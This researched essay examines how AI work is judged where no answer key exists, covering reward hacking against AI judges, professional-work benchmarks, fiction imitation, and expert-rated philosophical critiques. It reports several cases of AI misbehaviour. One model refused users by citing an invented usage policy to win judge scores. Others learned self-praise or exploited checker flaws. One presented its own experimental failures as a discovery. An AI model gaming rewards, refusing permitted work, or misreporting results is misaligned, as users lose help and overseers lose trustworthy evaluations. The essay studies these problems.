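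A small model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training with the ordinary judge. After training with the judge that rewarded self-praise, it scored 36.1, so that training had made its medical advice worse. Both judges used the same rubric.

Models exploited some flaws sooner than others. In a test of following instructions, a model began to exploit a bonus for certain words at about step 116, but a bonus for self-praise only at step 478. The favoured words were slightly more common in good answers, so ordinary training made them more frequent, while self-praise was more common in bad answers. In two of the eight combinations of task and flaw, the model never exploited the flaw, perhaps because it rarely happened to produce the rewarded feature.

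This suggests that the most dangerous flaws are those that most resemble real quality. A preference for advice that sounds confident or thorough would be easy for a model to discover and hard for an expert to notice.

#### A refusal that won prizes

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. The researchers treated a large OpenAI model as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Some judges scored immediately, and others reasoned first.

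Models trained with the quick judges showed the usual pattern, in which their scores from the small judge kept rising while those from the large model began to fall. Models trained with the reasoning judges got very high scores from the large model too, which looked like success.

When the researchers read the answers, they found that one of these models had stopped doing what users asked. It would refuse by citing a usage policy it had invented to fit the request, and then call its refusal appropriate. The large model gave such answers high marks, although its instructions included a rule meant to prevent this kind of manipulation.

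The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, which judges a public test called Arena-Hard. In the creative writing part, the small model beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above several much stronger models. Anyone who asked for a story and got a refusal would see the problem at once, so a human expert who reads a small random sample of answers can catch some failures that a more elaborate AI judge misses.

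#### Random and exploitable errors

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that how often a judge makes mistakes matters less than whether a model can learn to cause them. In one study, researchers reversed the reward on a random 40% of mathematics questions, and the trained model still got 72.0% right, compared with 75.9% without the errors. In another, a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model solved 0.6% of arithmetic problems instead of 85.6%.

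Random mistakes cancel out over many examples, as independent errors do across many chess players. When mistakes follow a pattern, reinforcement learning makes them worse, because the model learns to produce that pattern.

AI judges also share many of their mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading AI judges are worth about two independent ones. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, the average of n judges is worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Nine judges would therefore be worth two if ρ were about 0.44.

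Researchers are trying to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of the criteria at each training step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for faults in a rubric and repairs them before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* measures reward hacking with a stronger AI judge, but notes that this judge can also be wrong.

### How much demonstrations can do

Reinforcement learning is not always worth the trouble. In a November 2026 study, *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) taught a small model to diagnose faults in computer systems that train AI. A program checked the answers, so no judge could be fooled. On the harder test problems, the results were:

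| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.309 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.325 |
| 1,200 demonstrations | 0.828 |
| Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 0.830 |

The demonstrations produced 75% of the possible improvement. Reinforcement learning then added too little to distinguish from chance, although it produced a tiny but real gain on a different set of problems.

Sagtani and Garg suggest an explanation. After learning from demonstrations, the model usually made the same mistake every time it attempted a problem. Reinforcement learning favours attempts that score above the average for that problem, so the model improves only if some attempts happen to score higher than others. If all eight attempts score 0.75, the model learns nothing from them.

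The study's demonstrations were perfect answers from the program that generated the problems, and no human experts were involved. It tested only one small model, with a short period of reinforcement learning. Its results support buying good demonstrations first when a model is far below expert level. They provide little evidence about a model already at that level, since no one could then supply perfect answers.

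Demonstrations can also supply what a success metric leaves out. A program that passes its tests may still be an unreadable rewrite of the original. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Right in the Right Way* by training a second model, called a *discriminator*, to tell human work from the model's. The reward for each attempt was:

(1 if it passes the check, 0 if it fails) × probability that a human wrote it

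The discriminator might give a correct repair that rewrites a whole program a 10% chance of being human work, so the repair would earn a reward of 0.1. A correct one-line repair might earn 0.7, and any incorrect repair earns nothing. The discriminator kept learning during training, so a trick that made the model's work look human would soon stop working.

On the bug-fixing problems, this raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as training on the tests alone, while keeping the changes as small as a human programmer's. The method also reduced reward hacking. In a number puzzle with a deliberately faulty checker, ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to exploit the fault. With the discriminator, genuine accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, because answers that exploited the fault did not look like those of people who had solved the puzzle.

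In a third test, on stories, an AI judge replaced the check. The model's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, still far below the 50% that would mean equality.

The discriminator penalises anything people would not have written, including improvements. In programming, a model can still outperform the people it learned from, because it can write in their style and be correct more often. Unlike code, a contract has no tests to pass, so the only reward left might be for resembling human writing. When Damani and colleagues trained a model to fix bugs using that reward alone, accuracy did not improve. They suggest this is because the size of a change is easy to see in a demonstration, while correctness is only implicit.

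### GDPval and its rivals

According to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, one group of experts designed GDPval's tasks, which would take a person four to seven hours on average. AI models and a second group of experts then did the tasks, and a third group graded the results without knowing which came from AI.

In OpenAI's first results, from September 2025, the best model performed slightly below professionals. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 on the same measure. Much stronger models have appeared since.

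A score that adds ties to wins can make a model look better than the professionals when the two are evenly matched. For example, a model that wins 40% of comparisons, ties 20% and loses 40% has a combined score of 60%, even though it wins only as often as it loses.

The choice of tasks also greatly affects how capable AI appears. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing occupations by their share of the economy. They prefer fields where they expect the best AI to be most valuable, including chip design, finance and law. The best model scored 12% on their test when they released it in November 2026. On Mercor's tasks in banking, law and consulting, the leading model has scored 75.5%. The two scores reflect different tasks and standards, so neither measures how much professional work AI can do.

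### Epoch's test of its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as designing charts and planning research. The group asked whether it would accept a model's work if an employee had submitted it, rather than whether the work was better than a person's. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that a score of 100% means the group could hand the task over to AI.

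The leading models in October 2026 met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues call this a failure, because they would have rejected or revised every piece of work had it come from a person. The models may also have met the easier criteria and missed the hard ones. They generally did better at well-defined tasks, such as coding, than at tasks that needed judgement. One model was given many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while a human designer made a simple one.

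In November, Hong (2026) reported on newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the criteria on average and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%, although the two score roughly the same on Epoch's index of other tests. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In October, Epoch had removed a basic charting task from the test because a model could usually do it in one attempt.

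When the models judged work themselves, they preferred their own to human work that Epoch considered better. Some of the faults in the models' work were factual errors rather than matters of taste. For example, GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, once set a limit so low in an experiment that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a discovery about the AI models it was studying.

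More capable models will not necessarily be fairer judges. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on Jinming Yang and colleagues' study of 20 models, which found that greater ability did not reduce models' preference for their own work and sometimes increased it. Any training method that uses a model's own judgement as the score would therefore reward the model for writing as it already does.

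### Winning a comparison

A blind comparison like GDPval's can give good evidence that professionals regularly prefer a model's reports to those of people with 14 years of experience in the field. The graders can't favour people over machines on principle, although they may recognise a model's style. They are also specialists, who should notice mistakes that most readers would miss.

A model that wins these comparisons is not necessarily superhuman. Its opponent on each task is one professional, often an ordinary one, and it could beat most professionals but still lose to the best. Winning also doesn't mean that the work is good enough to use. If both reports contain a serious error, one of them still wins, which is why Epoch's fixed standard is a useful addition. Conversely, an acceptable report can lose to an excellent one.

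Rare disasters are hard to see in an average. Suppose a model's contracts are slightly better than a lawyer's 95% of the time, but contain a ruinous clause the other 5%. Even if graders notice every such clause, the model wins 95% of the comparisons, but a sensible client would still choose the lawyer.

Graders may also miss problems, because they see a finished document for a limited time and do not see what happens when someone relies on it. A model trained on similar judgements has practised producing what graders like, whereas the professional was probably trying to satisfy a client. Some of the model's wins could therefore come from learning to appeal to graders, much as a smaller model learned to praise its own medical advice, though here the methods would be subtler and the judges human.

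Measuring outcomes could settle part of this. A company with many similar contracts could randomly assign some to an AI system and others to its lawyers, then count the disputes and losses in each group, much as the MASAI trial counted cancers that appeared after screening. The results might take years, and the company would have to accept the risk of being wrong in the meantime. This method would also work only for tasks that companies repeat often enough to compare results, which excludes the unusual cases for which clients pay the best lawyers.

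## Fiction: models trained on authors' books and judged by writers

Researchers who compare fiction by people and by AI usually ask readers which they prefer, because no later event exposes bad writing in a novel the way a dispute may expose bad drafting in a contract. Poor sales don't show that a novel is badly written, since many good novels also sell poorly.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared imitations of famous authors by trained writers and by AI models. Judges preferred the imitations by models trained on an author's complete works, even when the judges were the trained writers themselves. Among tasks with no agreed success metric, this is the clearest case of AI beating skilled people after learning from the best performers, though the result is narrower than it first appears.

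### Fifty authors and 28 imitators

The researchers and five doctoral students in English literature chose 50 authors with distinctive styles, including Virginia Woolf, Haruki Murakami and Han Kang. About two-thirds had won a major prize, and eight had won the Nobel Prize in Literature.

The imitators were 28 writers, nearly all from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing, such as the Iowa Writers' Workshop. Most had published in literary magazines. Chakrabarty and colleagues defend this choice by listing prize-winning authors who have an MFA and citing a *New Yorker* list of 20 notable young writers, 16 of whom had one. These examples show that successful authors often have the degree, but most people with the degree may still write less well than those authors.

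Each imitation was based on a real passage from one of the author's books. The imitator did not see the passage but received a detailed summary of what happens in it, 20 other extracts from the author's work and a description of the author's style, and then wrote a version of up to 450 words. The writers chose whom to imitate, had no time limit and earned $75 per passage. Three writers imitated each author.

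GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading models in 2024, first did the same task from the same instructions. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately for each of 30 living authors:

1. They bought the author's books and cut them into extracts of 250 to 650 words.
2. GPT-4o wrote a description of what happens in each extract.
3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to produce the author's extract when given the description.
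4. They gave the trained copy the summary of the test passage, which they had kept out of the training data.

This is behaviour cloning, with the description as the situation and the author's prose as the expert's action. The training data ranged from two books by Tony Tulathimutte to 22 by Murakami, and the median cost was $81 per author.

### What the readers chose

The 28 writers also served as judges, along with 516 general readers with college degrees. No writer judged their own work. Judges saw a human passage and an AI passage with the same content and chose the better written one. Nobody told them that either came from AI. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original and chose the imitation closer to it in style.

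| Judges and question | AI chosen, prompting alone | AI chosen, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers, style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |

The prompting figures are averages over the three models. For GPT-4o alone, fine-tuning raised the trained writers' preference on quality from 19% to 58%.

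Chakrabarty and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios, which can make the preferences look stronger than they were. When judging style, the trained writers chose the AI passage 74% of the time, or 2.86 times as often as the human one. The reported odds ratio is 8.16 because the analysis counts every judgement twice, once for each passage, which squares the ratio.

The trained writers' preference on quality is the most important result and the least certain. The researchers put the plausible range at 52% to 64%, which accounts for differences between judges but not for the small number of passages. The study used only one passage from each fine-tuned model, so all the judgements concern the same 30 AI passages.

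Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, counted each pair once, by a majority vote of its three trained judges. On quality, AI won 17% of the pairs with prompting alone and 62% after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the preferences of 131 general readers did not differ significantly from those of the trained judges. A larger group of 516 general readers favoured AI significantly more than the trained judges did.

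Results varied by author. With all judges pooled, the AI imitation of Cheryl Strayed won 93% of the comparisons on quality, while those of Kazuo Ishiguro and Min Jin Lee won 49%. These figures mostly reflect the views of general readers, who made seven-eighths of the judgements. Authors with more text available for training were not easier to imitate.

### The habits that fine-tuning removed

One test passage comes from a story by Tulathimutte in which a man emails everyone he knows to say he is gay and gets a disappointingly mild response. With prompting alone, GPT-4o wrote that the following weeks "stretched out like an overcooked spaghetti noodle". All three trained judges preferred the human version, and two of them criticized the spaghetti simile. The fine-tuned model compared the replies to "a turbocharged Like button". All three judges preferred its passage to the same human version,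 and one praised its "idiosyncratic narrative voice".

Clichés, ornate language and a tendency to explain everything are common in AI prose, and AI detectors can pick up on these habits. Detectors flagged 97% of passages from prompted models as AI, but only 3% (one of 30) of those from fine-tuned models. Among the passages from prompted models, readers were less likely to choose those that a detector rated as more AI-like. Clichés accounted for about 16% of this link, and adding two other measured features raised that to about 25%, so most of the link is still unexplained.

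Some of these habits may come from earlier training. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's usually safe, polite prose to the restrictions that developers add after a model has learned to predict text. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) suggests that training for safety and on people's preferences may discourage some kinds of conflict and transgression. If so, copying good authors helped partly by undoing what the model had learned from raters.

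The trained writers may also have recognised the prompted passages as AI and marked them down for it. One writer said in a later interview that "you want to always be picking the person". If they did, fine-tuning would have helped both by making the passages harder to recognise as AI and by removing some bad writing. In their written reasons, the judges cited specific faults, such as metaphors that did not fit the scene, which suggests that prejudice is not the whole explanation.

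### Who the models beat

Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't compare the models' writing with the original authors' passages, because judges might have read those passages before or found them online. The study therefore can't show that a model wrote better than the author it had learned from, let alone that it was superhuman. A model that imitates Han Kang may beat an MFA student's imitation without writing as well as Han Kang, just as the network that copied strong Go players was probably weaker than they were.

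The fine-tuned models largely lacked the kind of majority vote that helped the chess models, because each learned its style from one author and was sampled at a temperature of 1.

*When does AI threaten the meaning of human activities?* describes a more direct comparison by the novelist Vauhini Vara. Vara had a model generate passages from a novel Vara had written but not published, so nobody could recognise the originals. Seven readers who knew Vara's work well received two real excerpts and two AI-generated ones, and none identified more than half correctly. This suggests that a model can pass for the author it imitates over an excerpt, but it does not show whether the model's passages were better or worse than Vara's.

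The human writers also had some disadvantages. On average, fine-tuning used 583 times as much text as the prompt contained, though the writers may have read the authors' books before. They were at a stage when most writers are trying to develop their own voice, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon accept that the writers may not have been very good at mimicry. One writer said they had approached the task partly as paid labour. The researchers had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned passages, but the human writers had no editor.

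The summaries given to both people and models already contained much of the invention. In the summary of a passage by Ottessa Moshfegh, the narrator repeatedly watches footage of the September 11 attacks and admires the beauty and courage of a woman leaping from the North Tower. That image gives the passage much of its force, and every imitator received it. The contest therefore tested how well people and models could write supplied material in another writer's style.

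A 450-word passage also reveals little about plot, structure or character development. Chakrabarty and Dhillon say that their results support no conclusions about longer work, although they expect models to manage it eventually. *The AI Fiction Paradox*, published in March 2026, still describes long-form fiction as difficult for AI. But the models in the study are now two years old, so current ones may well write better passages from a prompt alone. In a March 2026 *New York Times* quiz, which Chakrabarty and colleagues cite in support of their findings, more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI text.

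### The case for preference as the metric

People write fiction mainly for others to read. If readers keep choosing the model's passages without knowing where they came from, it is hard to say what those readers have missed about the passages' quality. On this view, success in fiction can be measured by what readers prefer.

For some purposes, general readers' preferences are clearly the right standard. Chakrabarty and colleagues wanted to know whether AI imitations could take sales from the authors whose books trained the models, which matters in American copyright law. They treat the general readers as roughly representative of people who buy books, and a publisher loses those sales whether or not the buyers have good taste.

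Silver and Sutton's idea of a grounded reward also gives this view some support, because a reader who says they enjoyed a novel is reporting an actual consequence of reading it.

The study, however, asked judges which passage was better written and told them to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness, which is more like marking an essay than reading for pleasure. Better evidence of enjoyment would be whether people finished a book, recommended it or bought the author's next one. The judges also did not know that some passages came from AI, and Chakrabarty and colleagues say their study can't show whether the preference would hold if judges knew.

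Using preference as the metric requires deciding whose preference counts. General readers chose passages from GPT-4o, prompted but not fine-tuned, over those by MFA writers 62% of the time, while trained writers did so only 19% of the time.

### The case for preference as a proxy

On the opposing view, preference is evidence of quality, but people can prefer the worse work. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, quoted in *When does AI threaten the meaning of human activities?*, argued that activities such as music and chess have standards of excellence that newcomers must learn before they can judge well. He said that a new listener who doesn't accept this will never learn to appreciate Bartók's last quartets. He added that the standards themselves remain open to criticism.

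The judges' reasons fit this account. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers often praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow, while trained writers discussed the narrator's perspective and how particular images worked. One general reader complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for long sentences. *The AI Fiction Paradox* cites an earlier study in which non-expert readers rated poems by GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, above those of canonical poets on several measures. Judging quality by such readers' preferences would therefore rank GPT-3.5 above the poets whom critics have most admired for generations.

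Turning to experts helps only if their preferences are more reliable. The trained writers agreed with one another more than general readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the writers scored between 0.41 and 0.67, and general readers between 0.08 and 0.26. But people who took similar courses may have learned the same prejudices, much as the corn judges shared mistaken beliefs about good corn. One writer compared the "homogenizing voice of AI" to the effect of MFA programmes.

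Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after revealing which passages came from AI, and some had come to doubt their own choices. One worried about having looked mainly for readability and chosen the easier passage over the more original one. This may have been an excuse for an embarrassing result, but judging short extracts quickly could plausibly lead to such choices. Others said that the value of writing lies in the process, which is a way of seeing or thinking. That may be a good reason for people to keep writing, but it does not help a reader choose between two passages.

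The two views imply different outcomes for a model trained further, with reinforcement learning, to write whatever readers choose most often. If reader preference is the measure of quality, the model's fiction would improve for as long as its win rate rose, possibly far beyond the best human authors. If preference is only a proxy for quality, the model would eventually learn to exploit readers' weaknesses, as other models have exploited those of AI judges, and its fiction would get worse even as it kept winning.

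To show that this had happened, a defender of the proxy view would have to say what preference is a proxy for. It could be a proxy for the preferences of readers with more knowledge or time, including those who decide decades later which books are still worth reading. Fiction would then have a metric, but a very slow one. If preference is instead a proxy for a kind of quality that no reader's preference could ever reveal, nobody can show that the fine-tuned models fell short of the authors they copied, or that those authors were good teachers.

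## Philosophical argument: training a model on expert ratings

A philosophical argument can convince every reader and still be wrong, whereas a novel that readers love has succeeded at something even if critics dislike it. Philosophers also have no answer key, so they can't check how often the arguments that convince them are correct.

Several researchers, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, have looked for something in philosophy that experts can judge without knowing the answers, and have chosen objections. An expert reads a position and a critique of it, then rates how much the critique weakens the position. The researchers use these ratings to test AI models, and the ratings have also been used to train one.

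### Judging arguments instead of answers

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question *conceptual* if it has two properties:

- Nobody can realistically find out the true answer, and people don't agree on a method for settling it.
- People can still make progress by considering and debating arguments.

Whether humans have free will is a conceptual question, unlike whether a chemical causes cancer. Some topics contain both kinds of question. In the study of voting, for example, people can only argue about what makes an outcome fair, but they can prove whether a set of proposed rules contradicts itself.

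The project depends on the claim that judging an argument about a philosophical question is easier than answering the question. For example, utilitarianism says that people should do whatever produces the most well-being. One objection uses the trolley problem, in which many people think it matters how a death comes about as well as how many people die. Another is that the theory fails if the amount of well-being is infinite. Someone undecided about utilitarianism can still see that the first objection attacks something more central to the theory, while the second is harder to dispute. They can also see that the second hardly matters if the utilitarian has already limited the theory to finite amounts.

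Cooper and colleagues point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet both sides often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This is good evidence that philosophers can agree about arguments, but weaker evidence that they are right, since they may agree only because they had the same training.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that facts about how things are can't establish, on their own, how anyone ought to act. One position in the dataset offers a counterexample:

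1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and both premises look like statements of fact. Here are two of the critiques in the dataset:

- **Critique A:** the first premise already contains an "ought".
- **Critique B:** the "ought" is hidden in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

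Critique A fails because the first premise only reports a belief. Someone who thinks that nobody has any moral obligations could accept it. Three experts (Oesterheld, Cooper and Nguyen, in that order) rated both critiques from 0 to 1 on seven criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures | Critique A | Critique B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
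| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0, 0, 0.1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Clarity | How well a reader can pin down its meaning | 1, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

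Claude Opus 4, a leading model in 2025, gave critique A an overall score of 0.9. It reasoned that a premise reporting a moral belief covertly assumes the moral claim itself. This was one of its largest mistakes on the dataset, but Cooper and colleagues consider it fairly typical because the model reached a wrong conclusion without thinking much.

The experts could be wrong about critique B, even though their agreement is impressive. A defender of the argument could reply that the second premise has no moral consequences until someone adds what Aunt Dahlia believes. If she had no moral beliefs, the premise would not imply that anyone ought to do anything. This reply may fail, but it is serious, and a reader who saw only three ratings of 1 for strength would not suspect that it existed.

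### Who rates, and by what rules

The rubric defines strength and centrality as changes in how much someone should believe the position. Suppose the position is that Z is true if either X or Y is, and that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true. Z then has a 75% chance. Disproving X would reduce this to 50%, a fall of one third, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 0.33. If the critique only makes X half as likely as before, its strength is 0.5. Multiplying the two gives 0.17, meaning the critique has refuted about a sixth of the position.

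Raters start with this product and adjust it to get the overall rating. Insight and good writing might raise a 0.5 to a 0.6, while a perfect refutation in a muddled text full of errors might get only 0.5. A critique gets no credit for strength by saying that most philosophers reject the position. Raters must also treat each critique as if they had never thought of it, so that a familiar objection can still score well.

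The raters were four of the paper's five authors and two other people. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the first version of the dataset, and the others rated between 25 and 211 each. Oesterheld has published on decision theory, but no record of correct judgements could have shown that these six were the right people to ask. Rating a short critique took 5 to 15 minutes. After an early period, the raters no longer saw who or what had written each critique, although they could often tell when an AI had written it.

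When raters differed widely, they discussed why. A rater who had overlooked something could add a new rating and the reason for it, and the old rating stayed in the dataset. Cooper also rechecked her ratings where they differed most from those of the best AI judges. This may have caught some mistakes, but only ones that the AI judges did not share.

To measure agreement, four of the raters independently rated the same 52 critiques, and the other two rated some of them. The raters then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing the results. Cooper and colleagues told them to change a rating only in response to a specific point, not merely because others disagreed. The table compares each set of ratings with the average of the final ratings. Lower numbers mean closer agreement.

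| Ratings | Average difference from the final average |
|---|---|
| Each rater's final ratings | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| Each rater's first ratings | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

Most large disagreements arose because raters read a text differently or expected different amounts of detail, and the discussions resolved nearly all of them. In one case, raters agreed closely about a critique's strength but disagreed about whether its conclusion was true. This supports the idea that people can judge an argument separately from its conclusion.

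Three large disagreements remained. One was over a critique of the claim that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. In the critique's example, one person is born without legs and the government removes another's at birth. According to the critique, it is odd to say that only the second is unfree to walk, since neither can. Cooper rated the critique 0.35 overall, while the other three raters gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. The ratings depended partly on how convincing each rater found the example, which discussion could not settle.

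Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. The six raters shared a rubric that treats arguments as changes in probability, and a philosopher from another tradition might reject that rubric.

### What a score of 85 would mean

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) describes a larger version of the dataset, called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), with 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques, and more than half have no rating from anyone else.

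According to Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings. Even an ideal judge would score below 100, because the experts' ratings contain random errors that it would not reproduce. The team estimates that the best possible judge would score about 85, based on how closely the raters agree with one another.

LMCA makes up 60% of the team's Conceptual Reasoning Index, and two other tests make up 20% each. The first, DTBench, has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions that involve copies of oneself or accurate predictions of one's own behaviour. These questions have correct answers, and Claude Fable 5 got 98% right. Epoch AI notes that there are a further 130 questions about a model's attitudes, such as what it recommends in Newcomb's problem, a long-disputed puzzle in decision theory. The team leaves those out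 of the index.

The second test, ACCoRD, checks whether a model's answers are consistent. If a model gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, but gives a 40% chance that this claim and another are both true, it has made a mistake regardless of which claims are true. A perfectly consistent model can still be wrong about the important questions.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score in August, 73.6 out of an estimated ceiling of 91. On LMCA alone, the best models scored well below 85. Index scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and the team loosely expected models to start reaching LMCA's ceiling in about a year.

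Reaching the benchmark would not show that a model judges better than the experts. Suppose that 60% of the variation in a rater's marks reflects the true quality of the critiques, 12% comes from mistakes that all the raters share, and 28% comes from mistakes specific to that rater. A model that knew the true quality of every critique would have a correlation of √0.60, or 0.77, with the marks. A model that had also learned the shared mistakes would reach √0.72, or 0.85. The second model would score higher, although the first is the better judge.

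The ratings could still support the more modest claim that a model is better than an expert working quickly, by the standards of experts who had taken their time. Cooper's first ratings of the 52 test critiques differed from the final average by 0.123, and her rechecked ratings by 0.077. A model would meet the modest claim if it came closer to the final average than any rater's first attempt. The experts have no better standard to offer than their careful ratings. In *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, even Clay (2026), who is developing such a system, asks philosophers to help work out what would count as success.

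### A judge trained on a few hundred ratings

A later project used the ratings for training. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) describes how the researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, to rate critiques as the experts had:

1. The model reads a position and a critique, and has to answer with a single digit from 0 to 9, without reasoning first.
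2. Its rating is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability it gives each. If it gives 50% to 6 and 50% to 8, the rating is 7.
3. Training compares these probabilities with a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, and makes −Σ q(d) log p(d) as small as possible. Here q(d) is the bell curve's value for digit d, and p(d) is the model's probability for it.

This method is close to behaviour cloning, except that the model is penalised less for a small error than for a large one. The researchers chose this because the experts' ratings are uncertain. Training the model to reason before answering would have required experts to write out good reasoning for every critique, which takes much more work than giving a rating.

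The researchers measured how often the model put two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, weighting each mistake by the difference between the expert's ratings. Reversing two critiques rated 0.9 and 0.1 carries a penalty of 0.8, while reversing two rated 0.45 and 0.43 carries a penalty of only 0.02.

They divided the data into training and test sets in five different ways, and the trained model beat the untrained one on new critiques every time. It closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that reasoned before rating. In a follow-up on one of the five divisions, they trained for longer:

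| Training | Error in English | Error in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| Three passes through 343 critiques | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| Twelve passes through 262 critiques | 0.053 | 0.055 |

The longer training halved the error in English with fewer critiques, so the main experiments had probably stopped too early. Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.050 in a separate small test. The two figures come from different critiques, but they suggest that longer training could close most of the gap.

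Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. One test set contained 58 AI-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The untrained model rated 29% of these at 0.9 or more, and the trained model rated none of them that high. For 42 equally poor critiques written by people, the figures were 10% and none.

The untrained model may have rated fluent, confident writing as good argument. The way the dataset was built could also have contributed, because AI judges helped select the AI-written critiques, including some they had overrated. A model could therefore improve just by learning to give lower ratings to writing that sounds like AI.

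To test this, the researchers reworded the critiques and translated them into Mandarin. The trained model kept its advantage on the reworded versions. In Mandarin, it did worse than the untrained model in two of the five divisions. The researchers suspect this was partly because they stopped training too early, since longer training lowered the Mandarin error in the one division where they tried it. The results on reworded critiques show that the model had not just memorised the wording of its training examples, but it could still be using superficial cues that remain after rewording. For example, a model could learn that the experts usually give low ratings to critiques that accuse a position of ignoring something.

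At best, such a judge gives the same ratings as the experts, more cheaply and perhaps more consistently. Goldberg's formulas for psychologists had a similar advantage but still reflected the psychologists' mistaken beliefs. A judge can also learn to reject worthless critiques without being able to tell a good argument from one better than any philosopher has written.

The researchers want to use such judges as reward models to train other models to write better arguments. They expect reward hacking to be a major challenge, as it has been with judges of professional work.

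### Optimising for what sounds plausible

This kind of reward hacking exploits differences between the judge and the experts it copies. In an online discussion, Wei Dai, who has written for years about AI and the nature of philosophy, raised a more basic objection that applies even if the judge copies the experts perfectly.

Wei Dai argued that people who start out confused about philosophy can come to find any of several incompatible philosophies highly plausible, such as those of the analytic, continental and non-Western traditions, depending on the path they take. A developer who trains an AI to give answers that people find plausible has little reason to expect those answers to be true. The training would also make it harder to tell whether the AI was any good at philosophy, because the plausibility of its answers would no longer be evidence that they were true.

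Wei Dai would prefer to train AI in some other way, have an independent reason to think it will be competent, and then use plausibility only to detect errors. Ideally, people would first work out what philosophy is and how philosophical reasoning works. Wei Dai was unsure about all this, partly because those questions are still open.

Another participant asked how else anyone could train such an AI, and argued that most of the alternatives also optimise for what people find plausible. A model that imitates human philosophy learns from writing that already appealed to people. A developer could train only on questions where people are confident of the answers, but that confidence would still come from what they find plausible. Consistency checks also rely on a particular idea of plausibility. An AI could practise on tasks where good philosophy is useful, but the participant had no idea what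 those tasks would be. Even people who think alone keep judging how good an idea seems, so the participant doubted that anyone could avoid optimising for plausibility at some level.

Methods differ in how strongly they select for plausibility, though the reply is right that they all rely on it somewhere. A philosopher who thinks of five arguments and keeps the most convincing one selects for it only weakly, whereas training a model on millions of its own arguments and rewarding the ones the judge likes selects for it very strongly. If Claude Opus 4 were the judge, a model could score 0.9 for critiques like the one claiming to find an "ought" in Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, and it would learn to write more of them.

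The participant partly accepted this, noting that when someone thinks alone, the same person produces and judges the ideas, so there is no gap in ability. Much of the danger comes from such a gap. Closing it would reduce the risk that a model fools its judge, but Wei Dai's first point would remain, because a judge and a writer of equal ability could still follow the same reasoning to the same mistake.

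### Philosophy that people would endorse

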